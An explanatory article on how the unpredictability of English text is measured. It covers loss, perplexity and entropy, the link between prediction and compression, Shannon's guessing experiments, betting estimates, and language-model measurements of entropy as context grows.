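# The unpredictability of text and the limits of falling loss in language models

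## What does it mean to say that text is unpredictable?

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquire most of their knowledge by training on this one task over trillions of words. The loss measures how poor the predictions are, and developers have lowered it year after year with larger models and more data. It cannot fall for ever, because every text contains details that even a well-informed reader could not predict with certainty, such as the surname of a minor character, the figure in a lab report, or the choice between two equally suitable words. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the 1948 paper that founded information theory, introduced the mathematics for measuring this unpredictable part, which requires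 little more than logarithms and averages.

The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) starts from the fragment "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". A reader expects the next word to be "blue", "green" or "clear", not "refrigerator". A language model turns such expectations into probabilities that add up to 1, one for each token in its vocabulary. (A token is the unit the model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word.) The probability of a whole passage is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. This chain rule is exact, so a program that only predicts the next token also assigns a probability to every possible text.

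### Surprisal, loss and perplexity

The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave it before it appeared. A token given a probability of 1 has a surprisal of zero. With logarithms to base 2, a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the surprisals of the tokens in a passage add up to the surprisal of the passage. Machine learning researchers mostly use natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

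The cross-entropy loss is a model's average surprisal per token on real text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the negative natural log of that probability is the token's surprisal. Averaging the surprisals of all the tokens gives the loss. Raschka was explaining a chart OpenAI had just published of its own models' losses, which the chart labelled log-perplexity, another name for the same quantity. The text must be new to the model. Jurafsky and Martin warn that if test sentences are in the training data, the model gives them artificially high probabilities, which makes the measured loss too low.

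Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it faced 20 equally likely options. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a language of three words, "red", "blue" and "green". A model that gives each word probability 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on any text in that language. A second model that gives "red" 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of only 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue", although three words remain possible at every step. They also compare three simple models on *Wall Street Journal* text. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, the one that used the previous word had 170, and the one that used the previous two words had 109.

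### Entropy, and the error on top of it

All these numbers reflect both the difficulty of the text and the shortcomings of the model. To separate the two, suppose we know the true probabilities. At some point in a text, exactly four words can follow. Of all the texts that writers might produce with this beginning, half continue with A, a quarter with B, and an eighth each with C and D, as in a small example from Shannon's paper. An ideal predictor uses exactly these probabilities. A model that has learned which four words are possible, but not how often each occurs, gives each a probability of 1/4.

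| Next word | True probability | Surprisal, ideal predictor | Surprisal, equal guesses | Binary code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 bits | 2 bits | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 bits | 2 bits | 111 |
| Average | | 1.75 bits | 2 bits | 1.75 digits |

Each average weights a word's surprisal by how often the word really occurs. For a predictor that has the probabilities right, the average is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. This is the entropy of the next word, which is a property of the text. The other model averages 2 bits. The extra 0.25 bits come from the model's error, and information theorists call this amount the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's.

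The same split holds in general. Write p(x) for the true probability of word x and q(x) for the model's. Then

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

or, in words, loss = entropy + divergence. The divergence is never negative. This follows from the fact that ln t is at most t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Put t = q(x)/p(x), and minus the divergence, which is Σ p(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)], comes to at most Σ q(x) − Σ p(x), which is at most zero. Equality requires q and p to agree on every word. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, apply the inequality to each context separately: whatever the model has read so far, its expected loss on the next token is at least the entropy there, and matches it only if the model's probabilities are the true ones.

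The entropy is a lower bound on a model's expected loss, so a model can score below it only by luck, on a short sample. For example, a model that gives A a probability of 97% and each of the other words 1% scores 0.04 bits per word on a stretch of text that contains only A. Over a long text from the same source, it averages 3.34 bits per word, much worse than the model that guesses evenly.

Nobody knows the true probabilities of real text, so we can measure a model's loss but not how much of it is entropy and how much is divergence. The identity still tells us that the entropy is no higher than the loss of the best model. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) use language models to set this kind of upper bound in *Large language models and the entropy of English*.

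### Why prediction and compression are the same task

Shannon listed three reasonable properties for a measure of uncertainty. It should vary smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely options, and stay the same when one choice is split into two successive ones. He proved that only entropy has all three, up to a choice of unit. But he put little weight on that proof, and wrote that the real justification for entropy would lie in its implications. The main implication concerns how short a message can be made.

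The last column of the table gives each word a string of binary digits, short for common words and long for rare ones. No string is the beginning of another, so a receiver can split the stream back into words without separators. The average is 1.75 digits per word, equal to the entropy, and no code that allows perfect recovery can have a lower average. Someone who believed the four words were equally likely would give each a two-digit string and use a quarter of a digit more per word than necessary, which again equals the divergence.

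The code works out neatly because all the probabilities are powers of one half. Arithmetic coding, which dates from the 1970s, handles any others. It divides the interval between 0 and 1 among the possible next words in proportion to their probabilities, so that A gets the stretch from 0 to 0.5, B the stretch from 0.5 to 0.75, and so on. If the text begins with A, the coder keeps the stretch from 0 to 0.5 and divides it in the same proportions. If B comes next, it keeps 0.25 to 0.375. After the last word, the coder sends enough binary digits to identify the remaining interval. For "A B" these are 010, the same as in the table. The width of the final interval is the product of the words' probabilities, and identifying an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w digits. The length of the compressed file is therefore the model's total surprisal on the text, plus at most two digits if the arithmetic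 is exact. The receiver recovers the words by running the same model and repeating the divisions. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) therefore equates compressed length with the model's cross-entropy on the text, so the result depends almost entirely on the quality of the predictions.

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues compressed a gigabyte of English Wikipedia. The standard compressor gzip reduced the file to 32.3% of its size. Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, reduced it to 8.3%, even though it had to work on separate chunks of 2,048 bytes. On the same chunks, gzip reduced it only to 48.1%. The 8.3% figure leaves out the model's parameters, which take up about 140 gigabytes, so gzip would be far better for anyone who had to send the model along with the file. Loss therefore measures how briefly one can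 describe a text to someone who already has the model.

A compressor can also serve as a predictor. With gzip, one appends each candidate continuation to the text so far, compresses the result, and measures how many bits the continuation adds to the compressed file. A continuation that adds k bits gets a probability of 2^−k. Delétang and colleagues used this method to generate text, images and sound from gzip, though its image completions were much noisier than Chinchilla's.

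### Nats per token and bits per character

Compressed size is measured for the whole text, but loss per token also depends on how a model divides the text into tokens. A model that uses longer tokens makes fewer predictions per page, each of them harder, so its loss per token is higher even if it predicts the page just as well. Jurafsky and Martin say that perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies.

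The remedy is to divide the total surprisal by something that belongs to the text:

bits per character = (nats per token ÷ 0.693) ÷ (characters per token)

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Scheibner and colleagues found that the tokenizer of OLMo 2, an open model, averages 4.79 characters per token on a large collection of English web pages. With that tokenizer, a loss of 2.4 nats per token on those pages would be 3.46 bits per token, or 0.72 bits per character. If a second model's tokens average 4 characters and it predicts the same pages equally well, at 0.72 bits per character, its loss is 2.0 nats per token. That is a sixth lower only because its tokens are shorter.

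Many researchers divide by bytes, the units in which computers store text. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses the formula above with tokens per byte in place of tokens per character. For plain English, the per-byte and per-character figures are nearly equal, because an unaccented letter takes one byte. They differ in other scripts such as Khmer, where a character typically takes three bytes (*Apples to Apples?*, 2026), so the choice of unit can change a comparison between languages. Chinchilla's 8.3% corresponds to 0.66 bits per byte.

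Bits per byte is not a perfectly neutral measure either. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, calculated it for untrained models that give every token the same probability. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scores better than both smaller and larger ones, even though none of these models has learned anything. The scores differ because equal token probabilities imply a different distribution over text for each vocabulary, and some of these distributions are closer to English. They also found that, across models that differ mainly in their tokenizers, bits per byte correlates only weakly with scores on tests of grammar, mathematics and programming. That is a serious objection to using it to rank models by usefulness. It matters less for measuring unpredictability, because only the true distribution attains the best expected bits per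 byte.

### What more context can do

The four-word example had a single fixed context. In running text, the entropy of the next token varies, from high at the start of a sentence to close to zero in the middle of a stock phrase. It also depends on how much of the preceding text the predictor is given. The conditional entropy H_n is the average uncertainty about the next token for an ideal predictor given the previous n tokens. H_0 is the uncertainty with no context.

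A simple example is an artificial source that produces only 0s and 1s. After a 0, either digit is equally likely, and after a 1, the next digit is always 0. In the long run a third of the digits are 1s, so the uncertainty without context, H_0, is 0.918 bits. A predictor given the previous digit has 1 bit of uncertainty two thirds of the time and none the rest of the time, so H_1 is 0.667 bits. Earlier digits give no further information, so H_2, H_3 and all the rest equal H_1.

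Seeing a 0 raises the uncertainty from 0.918 bits to 1, so context can make a particular prediction harder. It cannot make prediction harder on average, because a predictor can always ignore extra information. Shannon proved that, for any two events, the average uncertainty about one given the other is at most the uncertainty about it alone. Adding one older token to a context of n tokens therefore lowers the average uncertainty about the next token or leaves it the same. If the source is stationary, meaning that its statistics are the same at every position, then n tokens of context reduce uncertainty by the same average amount anywhere in the text, and H_{n+1} is never greater than H_n. Since H_n never rises as n grows and cannot go below zero, it must approach a limit, which is the entropy rate, H_∞.

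Real text satisfies the assumption only roughly. A training collection mixes recipes, court rulings and computer code, and the opening tokens of a document help prediction largely by showing which kind it is. The lowest attainable loss also depends on the conditions of the test. Riechers and colleagues write a model's expected loss on a window of text as a sum over positions, and the early positions have little context. If each window starts with no earlier context, a perfect model reading windows of 4,096 tokens would score the mean of H_0 to H_4095, which is above H_∞ unless context makes no difference.

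Researchers have estimated this floor for English from people's guesses, from the losses of models, and from the irreducible loss, which is the constant that remains when they fit a curve to falling loss. It is less clear whether the floor is one fixed number. H_n might level off after a few sentences or keep falling over whole books, and the floor may also depend on who is predicting. Shannon gives the example of a machine that prints the digits of π. The sequence has zero entropy because a second machine could compute it, but an engineer may choose to treat the digits as random, and a predictor that does so has a loss of 3.32 bits per digit. The divergence measures the gap between a given model and the floor in bits, but it doesn't show whether the model has missed one general rule or a million rare facts. Describing what is left to learn requires a measure of structure as well as one of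 randomness, and statistical complexity is the leading candidate.

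## How has the unpredictability of English been measured?

One way to measure conditional entropy is to count how often each letter follows each context. Shannon did this with published frequency tables, using an alphabet of 26 letters and the space. If all 27 symbols were equally likely, each would carry 4.76 bits. Accounting for letter frequencies lowers that to 4.03 bits, knowing the previous letter lowers it to 3.32, and knowing the previous two lowers it to 3.1. The tables stopped there, and longer ones would hardly have helped, because there are about 200 trillion possible contexts of ten symbols and almost none of them occur often enough in any collection of text to give reliable counts. Later researchers mostly replaced the tables with predictions, made at first by people fluent in English and then by computer models trained on English text.

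### The guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon asked a subject to guess the first letter of an unfamiliar passage. The subject kept guessing until correct, then moved on to the next letter with the text so far in view. In one passage of 102 letters and spaces, the subject was right on the first guess 79 times and on the second 8 times, and needed more than five guesses only 8 times. Errors were most common at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations are possible.

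The experiment turns the passage into a list of numbers, one for each letter, showing how many guesses the subject needed to get it right. Shannon pointed out that this list contains the same information as the passage. An identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could recover the text from the list. Where the list has a 5, for example, the twin's fifth guess is the right letter. One can therefore learn about the entropy of the text by studying the numbers.

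Write q₁ for the share of letters that the subject gets at the first guess, q₂ for the share at the second, and so on. Shannon proved that, for an ideal predictor, the conditional entropy H lies between two sums:

Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ H ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

The four-word example from the previous section shows where the gap comes from. Suppose the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If every context leaves the same four options with exactly those probabilities, the entropy is 1.75 bits. But the shares would be the same if a quarter of the contexts left only one possible continuation, another quarter left two equally likely ones, and the remaining half left four equally likely ones. The entropy would then be ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.25 bits. The guess numbers are compatible with both cases, and the two sums give the two entropies, 1.25 and 1.75 bits. *Evaluating the Human Language Model* attributes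 the width of Shannon's range for English to the same ambiguity, made worse by how strongly the shares favour the first guess.

For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 short passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and let the subject consult a dictionary and frequency tables. With 7 to 14 letters of context, the upper bound was about 2 bits per letter and the lower bound about 1. In a further test with about 100 letters of context, the subject's first guess was right 80 times out of 100, and the bounds fell to 1.3 and 0.6 bits. Shannon concluded that English carries about one bit per letter.

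These bounds depend on how the counts are smoothed. Shannon smoothed them before calculating, but from the same 100 predictions, *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* gets an upper bound of 1.24 bits without smoothing and 1.43 with a different smoothing. The lower bound has a more serious problem, because its proof requires ideal guesses, while the upper bound holds however badly the subject guesses. Poor guessing spreads the shares more evenly, which raises both sums, so the supposed lower bound could exceed the true entropy. Shannon knew this, and relied on rough calculations suggesting that the bound was loose enough to more than offset human error.

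All of Shannon's predictions came from one person, his wife. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, repeated the game online with 683 people, who predicted 172,954 characters in sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. To test the effect of sample size, they calculated upper bounds from subsets of their data, extrapolating each to unlimited context. With 100 sessions per subset, most upper bounds fell between 1.12 and 1.47 bits, with a mean of 1.34. With 1,000 sessions, the mean was 1.41. Small samples tend to miss rare, surprising letters, which makes English look more predictable than it is.

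Ren and colleagues' final figure is nevertheless lower than Shannon's, at 1.22 bits. They used only the 1,000 sessions with the fewest guesses per character, reasoning that entropy concerns the best possible prediction and weaker players should not count. That is fair, but sessions picked for their good scores will also include easy sentences and lucky runs, and players could have looked sentences up. The lowest upper bound the researchers measured directly, without selecting players or extrapolating, was 1.41 bits, at the 70th character.

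### Betting on the next letter

In *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (1978), Thomas Cover and Roger King turned the guessing game into gambling to measure how sure the subject was, which the number of guesses does not show. The subject divides some capital among the 27 symbols. The stake on the symbol that comes next pays 27 times its value, and the other stakes are lost. The subject then divides all the resulting capital among the symbols again for the next letter. In the long run, the capital grows fastest if the share staked on each symbol equals its probability.

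If the subject has staked a share b on the right letter, the capital changes by a factor of 27b. Multiplying these factors over n letters and taking logarithms gives

entropy estimate = log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ (final capital ÷ starting capital)

which is the subject's average surprisal, the same quantity as a language model's loss. At 1.3 bits per letter, the capital grows about elevenfold with every letter. Bets also remove the ambiguity in the four-word example. Someone who knew the probabilities would stake everything where only one continuation was possible, and the estimate would come out at 1.25 or 1.75 bits, depending on the text. *Experiments on predictability of word in context* remarks that it is not self-evident that people bet optimally. Probably they do not, but over a long text bad bets only lose money and push the estimate up, so it remains an upper bound.

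In Cover and King's first experiment, twelve people bet on 75 letters of the Jefferson biography, and their estimates ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits. Since they all had the same text, the spread reflects differences between the people. In the second, two others bet on 220 letters of a popular psychology book, and their estimates were 1.26 and 1.30 bits. The method is exhausting because the subject has to set odds on 27 symbols for every letter. When Ren and colleagues tried it online, most of their subjects gave up, so the researchers went back to guessing.

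### From word counts to language models

Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, built a model at IBM that predicted each word from the two before it, using counts from 583 million words of news reports, parliamentary debates, office correspondence and other text. They tested it on the Brown Corpus (named after the university), a collection of 500 samples of American prose printed in 1961, about 6 million characters long. The model needed 1.75 bits per character, of which 1.61 went to predicting the words and the rest to spelling unknown words and encoding capital letters and spacing. The standard Unix compression program needed 4.43 bits per character for the same corpus.

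The figure is higher than Shannon's partly because the model had to predict 95 symbols, including capitals, digits and punctuation. But Brown and colleagues also thought that people would predict better than their model, whose approach they called "almost moronic" as linguistics. They published the bound as a challenge and expected others to lower it. By 2019, according to Ren and colleagues, the neural network Transformer-XL had reached 1.08 bits per character on Wikipedia text in the 27-symbol alphabet, below their own figure for people. The network could use several hundred characters of context, while their human players had about 70.

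In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, over 925 stories posted on Reddit and added up the surprisal in each. Plotted against story length, the totals lie roughly along a straight line with a slope of 2.56 nats (3.69 bits) per token. Zhong and colleagues take a token to be three to four characters, which gives 1.23 to 0.92 bits per character, in line with Shannon's estimate. This conversion is approximate because the number of characters per token varies with the tokenizer and the text. At 4.79 characters per token, the average that Scheibner and colleagues found for a different tokenizer on web pages, the same surprisal per token would be 0.77 bits per character.

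The stories come from a dataset published in 2018, several years before Llama-3.3. If the model's training data included some of them, its loss on them is too low.

### Does the shape of a story explain the number?

Zhong and colleagues tried to explain why the figure is about 2.5 nats per token. They start from the way a story divides into episodes, episodes into smaller events, and so on down to single words, and they model this as a random process. They place three dividers at random in a text, which splits it into at most four non-empty chunks, then split each chunk the same way until every piece is a single token or fails to split. The result is a tree. A text of 100 tokens has 176,851 possible first splits, all equally likely in the model, so the first split alone carries about 12 nats of entropy. Added up over all levels, the entropy of the tree grows in proportion to the length of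 the text, at about 2.5 nats per token.

That is very close to 2.56, and the authors arrived at the number four independently of this comparison. They asked a language model to divide real stories into coherent chunks, level by level, and compared the chunk sizes with the random model's predictions. The maximum number of chunks that fitted best was two for AI-generated stories for small children, three for children's stories written by people, four for the Reddit stories and six for modern poetry. Llama's loss rose in the same order, and in each case was close to the entropy of the corresponding random tree. This is the best evidence for their account, although it rests on four collections of text.

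Still, the random model takes no account of meaning. When Zhong and colleagues divided the same stories at random, the chunk sizes fitted the theory even better than those of the meaningful chunks, with a divergence of 0.031 against 0.054. The two procedures differ in where they cut. In 26 stories in which a linguist had marked the clauses, the language model's trees kept 73% of the clauses intact as chunks, while the random trees kept 2%. So chunk sizes, and any entropy calculated from them, would look much the same if a story were cut up without regard to meaning.

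The estimate for the trees also leaves too little entropy for the words. A tree records where the divisions fall and contains no words. If each text has one tree, the entropy of the text is the entropy of its tree plus the entropy of the words given the tree. With 2.5 nats per token for the tree and 2.56 for the whole text, only 0.06 would be left for the words. Someone who knew only the sizes of a story's chunks could then reproduce almost all of it, which is absurd. The 2.5 is probably too high, because real divisions follow clause boundaries, which makes real trees more predictable than random ones. Zhong and colleagues also got about 2.5 nats per token when they scored the real trees, but they used the random model's probabilities, which can only overstate the entropy of the trees.

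They acknowledge that the result is sensitive to how the smallest chunks split, and that the theory leaves out word choice, syntax and knowledge of the world. They still see the agreement as a sign that a text's organisation accounts for a major part of its unpredictability. That may be true, but the matching numbers don't establish it.

### Why there is no good lower bound

Since a predictor's loss is the entropy plus its own error, every estimate from bets or from a model is an upper bound on the entropy. Knowledge of the test text can easily invalidate that bound. Brown and colleagues note that even restricting their alphabet to the characters in the test sample would have done so.

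A lower bound would have to hold for every possible predictor, including ones nobody has thought of. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that establishing a useful bound is nearly impossible without assumptions about the source. Suppose we collect a million different passages of 1,000 characters each. They could come from a source with an enormous range of things to write, or from a machine that picks at random from a fixed list of 200 trillion passages, since a million draws from that list would probably contain no repeats. The machine's entropy is only 47.5 bits per passage, or about 0.05 bits per character. A method that gives a correct lower bound for any source, with high confidence, therefore can't give a bound much above 0.05 bits per character for English from a sample of this size. In general, the highest bound it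 can certify grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples.

No one believes that English comes from a fixed list, but ruling out such possibilities requires assumptions about how people produce text. A lower bound on the unpredictability of English is therefore only as reliable as those assumptions. McAllester and Stratos show that upper bounds from a model's loss do not have this limitation.

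Some researchers estimate entropy from counts in the text itself. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (Scharringhausen, 2026) does this for a collection of American English and for essays generated by 18 language models. The method measures conditional entropy for contexts of up to six characters, fits a falling exponential curve, and takes the level at which the curve flattens as the entropy rate. The estimates were 0.716 bits for written English, 1.255 for spoken English and about 0.6 for the models' essays. Scharringhausen labels these as bits per word, but they are almost certainly bits per character, since the contexts are measured in characters. A rate of 0.716 bits per word would also mean about 0.13 bits per character for written English, far below every other estimate here.

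Even then, the estimates are hard to trust. An alphabet of about 45 symbols allows 8 billion possible strings of six characters, and the written collection has only 11.5 million words. A context that occurs only once has only one recorded continuation, so it looks perfectly predictable, and the estimate for long contexts drops for lack of data. Scharringhausen warns about this undersampling. Two of the estimates for the models' essays were below zero, which is impossible for an entropy, and one of those was for a sample of 10.6 million words, nearly as large as the written collection. The comparison between people and models is also weakened because all the essays answered the same 1,073 prompts, about countries, capitals, apples, animals and physical constants, so some of their repetitiveness comes from the prompts.

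*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) handles scarce data more carefully. Its estimator discards strings that occur too rarely and groups contexts with similar continuations. It gives 0.77 bits per character for books from Project Gutenberg and 0.74 for long prose by GPT-5, both in the 27-symbol alphabet. These values are plausible, but they are not guaranteed upper or lower bounds because the estimator takes its probabilities from the text it is measuring.

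### Which English?

The main measurements used different texts as well as different predictors:

| Measurement | Predictor | Text | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | One person guessing | Biography of Jefferson | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Cover and King | Twelve people betting | Biography of Jefferson | 1.29 to 1.90 |
| Cover and King | Two people betting | Popular psychology | 1.26 and 1.30 |
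| Brown and colleagues | Word counts | Mixed American prose | 1.75 |
| Ren and colleagues | 683 people guessing | *Wall Street Journal* | 1.41; 1.22 for the best sessions, extrapolated |
| Zhong and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Reddit stories | About 0.9 to 1.2 |

Shannon noticed that subjects usually did somewhat worse on newspapers, scientific writing and poetry than on ordinary literary prose. Ren and colleagues describe a later experiment by Moradi and colleagues in which eight people played the guessing game on four books, including a romance novel, a textbook on signal processing and an aviation manual. Their upper bounds at 32 characters ranged from 1.62 to 3.00 bits. With so few players, it is hard to separate the difficulty of a book from the skill of the person guessing.

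A single language model can predict text from every genre with the same parameters, though perhaps not with the same ability. Zhong and colleagues found children's stories the most predictable and modern poetry the least, with fiction in between. Scheibner and colleagues also found that a model needed more bits per character for poems than for web pages or Wikipedia articles. They could not say how much of this difference was due to poetry itself and how much to the models' training, which may have included relatively few poems. A model trained on little verse will predict it badly, so its loss may be much further above the entropy for verse than for web pages.

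## Does unpredictability level off as more context is given?

Shannon's measurements are too sparse to show whether unpredictability levels off. At the 15th letter of a passage, the bounds on conditional entropy were 2.1 and 1.2 bits. The next measurement, the 100-letter test, gave bounds of 1.3 and 0.6 bits, and there was none beyond that. Many later readers assumed that the curve flattens at about one bit per letter. Shannon was more cautious, and wrote that English might be even more predictable once structure across paragraphs and chapters was counted, though the figures would become more erratic and depend more on the type of text.

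In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg argued that the flattening was a misreading of Shannon's graph. He replotted the graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, where a straight line indicates a power law. *Excess entropy in natural language* (Dębowski, 2011) recounts that about a dozen points lay on a "straightish line". Hilberg concluded that H_n, the uncertainty about the next character given the previous n, falls in proportion to 1/√n and never levels off.

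Shannon's bounds allow both readings. A constant 1.25 bits fits within the bounds at both 15 and 100 letters of context. A fall from 2.0 bits at 15 letters to 0.77 bits at 100, the drop that the square-root law requires, also fits.

The two readings imply very different amounts of information in a long text. Suppose that the 100th character of a novel carries 1 bit. If H_n stays at 1 bit from there on, a novel of 500,000 characters contains about 500,000 bits. Under Hilberg's law, H_n is 10/√n, so the sum over the whole novel is about 20√n, or 14,000 bits, and the last character carries 0.014 bits. The total keeps growing with length, but a text four times as long contains only twice as much information, so the entropy per character tends to zero.

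In *Entropy and Long range correlations in literary English*, Ebeling and Pöschel found the inverse-square-root decay in *Moby Dick* and Grimms' fairy tales after correcting for the limited length of the texts. But they could detect correlations across only a few hundred letters.

### Slow decline without a zero limit

Hilberg's conjecture combines a claim about how H_n falls with a claim about where it ends up. Łukasz Dębowski, a Polish mathematician who has worked on the conjecture for two decades, separated them. *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* restates the law so that it holds whatever the entropy rate is. For example, let

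H_n = H_∞ + A/√n

The total entropy of n characters is then about nH_∞ + 2A√n. The information that the first half of the text gives about the second equals the sum of the two halves' entropies minus the entropy of the whole. The H_∞ terms cancel, leaving 0.83A√n, so the result is the same whether the floor is zero or one bit. *L²M* (2025), a paper on language models with long contexts, does this calculation for any power and calls the weaker claim the relaxed Hilberg conjecture. Under either version, the information that the past gives about the future grows without limit.

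That growth is unusual. According to *Hilberg Exponents* (2014), when a source has a fixed number of parameters, the information shared by two adjacent blocks grows only as the logarithm of their length, because more text only makes the estimates of those parameters more precise. Growth as a power of the length requires an endless supply of new things to learn.

Dębowski's standard example is a family of artificial sources called Santa Fe processes, which draw on an endless list of yes-or-no facts whose answers are fixed at random. Each statement in the text names a fact and gives its answer, and common facts come up far more often than rare ones. A reader who has met a fact before can predict its answer the next time. As the text goes on, the reader learns rarer and rarer facts, and the uncertainty falls as a power law. It doesn't fall to zero, because nobody can predict which fact will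 come up next. *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013) points out that nearly all the information one part of the text gives about another concerns the answers to these facts.

This picture implies a minimum vocabulary size. Dębowski's *On the Vocabulary of Grammar-Based Codes and the Logical Consistency of Texts* proves that a text of n letters that consistently describes n^b independent facts must contain at least about n^b/log n different "words", meaning the reusable strings in the shortest grammar that generates the text. Real vocabularies do grow roughly as a power of text length, but the theorem does not show that a text with a growing vocabulary describes a growing number of facts. Random typing that includes spaces also produces an ever-growing list of distinct words, and it describes no facts. Vocabulary growth is therefore consistent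 with the relaxed conjecture but does not establish it, and it has no bearing on whether H_∞ is zero.

### Extrapolating to unlimited text

Several researchers have tried to find the limit by fitting a curve to measurements and extending it. Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski made the largest attempt with compression in *Entropy Rate Estimates for Natural Language* (2016), using 20 collections of text in six languages, the largest 7.8 gigabytes. They compressed the first 64 characters of a collection, then the first 128, and kept doubling the length, recording the compressed bits per character each time.

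The estimate depends on the compressor. Dębowski (2014) warns in *Hilberg's Conjecture* that the Lempel-Ziv method, on which gzip is based, may do badly on the kind of source Hilberg had in mind. Takahira and colleagues used PPMd, which predicts each character from what followed the same string of characters earlier in the file. On random coin flips, PPMd's estimate was very close to the true value of 1 bit per flip, while the estimates from the Lempel-Ziv programs remained well above it.

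They compared several formulas, including Hilberg's with a constant added and a new one that puts the whole expression inside an exponential. The new formula, which approaches its limit more slowly, fitted best, with an average error of 0.0084 against 0.0113. It gives a limit of 1.134 bits per character for English, about 20% below the lowest rate they measured, and 3.849 bits for Chinese, where each character carries much more information. The exponent c, which sets the speed of the decline, was nearly the same in all six languages, and they take this as a sign that all languages are equally hard to learn.

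Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2018), in *Cross Entropy of Neural Language Models at Infinity*, replaced the compressor with neural networks. Their English model had 46 million parameters and was trained on news text. They varied the amount of training text and the length of context, up to 50 characters, then extrapolated the loss to infinite amounts of both. The lowest loss they measured was 1.21 bits per character.

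| Study | What goes to infinity | Formula for bits per character | Limit for English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takahira and colleagues | Text compressed, n | h + A/n^c | 1.304 |
| Takahira and colleagues | Text compressed, n | exp(h + A/n^c) | 1.134 |
| Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii | Training text, k | h + A/k^a | 1.144 |
| Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii | Training text, k, and context, n | h + A/k^a + B/n^b | 1.121 |

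(In the second row the limit is e^h; in the others it is h.)

The close agreement of the last three rows is weaker evidence than it seems. Takahira and colleagues say they falsify Hilberg's hypothesis, though they admit they can't completely exclude a zero rate. Their main argument is that a zero rate would make the fitted curve plunge for large n, whereas the last points bend slightly upwards. But n is the amount of text the compressor has read, and most of the decline comes from the compressor learning English from scratch. The compressor, PPMd, looks up each prediction using at most 32 characters. When the researchers shuffled the sentences of the *Wall Street Journal*, the results hardly changed for large amounts of text, so the compressor was gaining almost nothing from sentence order. Its curve would probably level off above zero even if H_n never stopped falling.

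The neural estimate has a similar weakness. Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii caution that their last fit is sensitive to missing data and to the range of the samples. Its values also look odd, because they imply that a network with 2 characters of context does only about 0.2 bits per character worse than one with unlimited context, while Shannon's tables give 3.1 bits for a predictor given only two letters. The network carries information from one character to the next, so it probably had access to more text than its nominal context length.

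Even perfect measurements over such a short range would not determine the limit. For example, two made-up curves, 0.5 + 2/√n and 1.92/n^0.23, never differ by more than 0.02 bits between 10 and 50 characters. At 10,000 characters, the first has nearly levelled off at 0.52 bits, while the second is at 0.23 and still falling toward zero. Every formula in the table has a positive limit unless the fitted limit happens to be zero, and data from short contexts do very little to push it there.

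### Measurements out to 10,000 characters

Large language models can use far longer contexts, so there is less need to extrapolate. Scheibner and colleagues measured loss against context length in four models: OLMo 2 (1 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 billion), Qwen3 (8 billion) and one they trained themselves (1.7 billion). For the main test, they took 30,000 long web pages from C4, a public collection. They averaged the surprisal at each position over all the pages and converted tokens to characters.

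The losses lie inside Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context. They keep falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the longest contexts in the test. None of the four curves levels off, and three of them nearly coincide beyond 1,000 characters. The researchers say this is consistent with Hilberg's idea that the limit might be zero, but the decline is much slower than measurements at shorter contexts suggested. The data are therefore evidence against both a plateau at 100 characters and the square-root law as Hilberg drew it.

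Average unpredictability falls as context grows because of two changes, which contribute about equally. The model's uncertainty falls close to zero for an increasing share of tokens. This might happen when a full name reappears after 2,000 words, or when a page keeps repeating a phrase. The remaining tokens also become slightly easier to predict.

On poetry from Project Gutenberg, the loss seems to plateau as context grows, while on Wikipedia and web pages it is still falling well beyond 1,000 characters. The plateau might be due to verse itself or to how the collection is put together, since a stretch of 8,000 characters can include several short poems, and an earlier poem may not help much in predicting the next.

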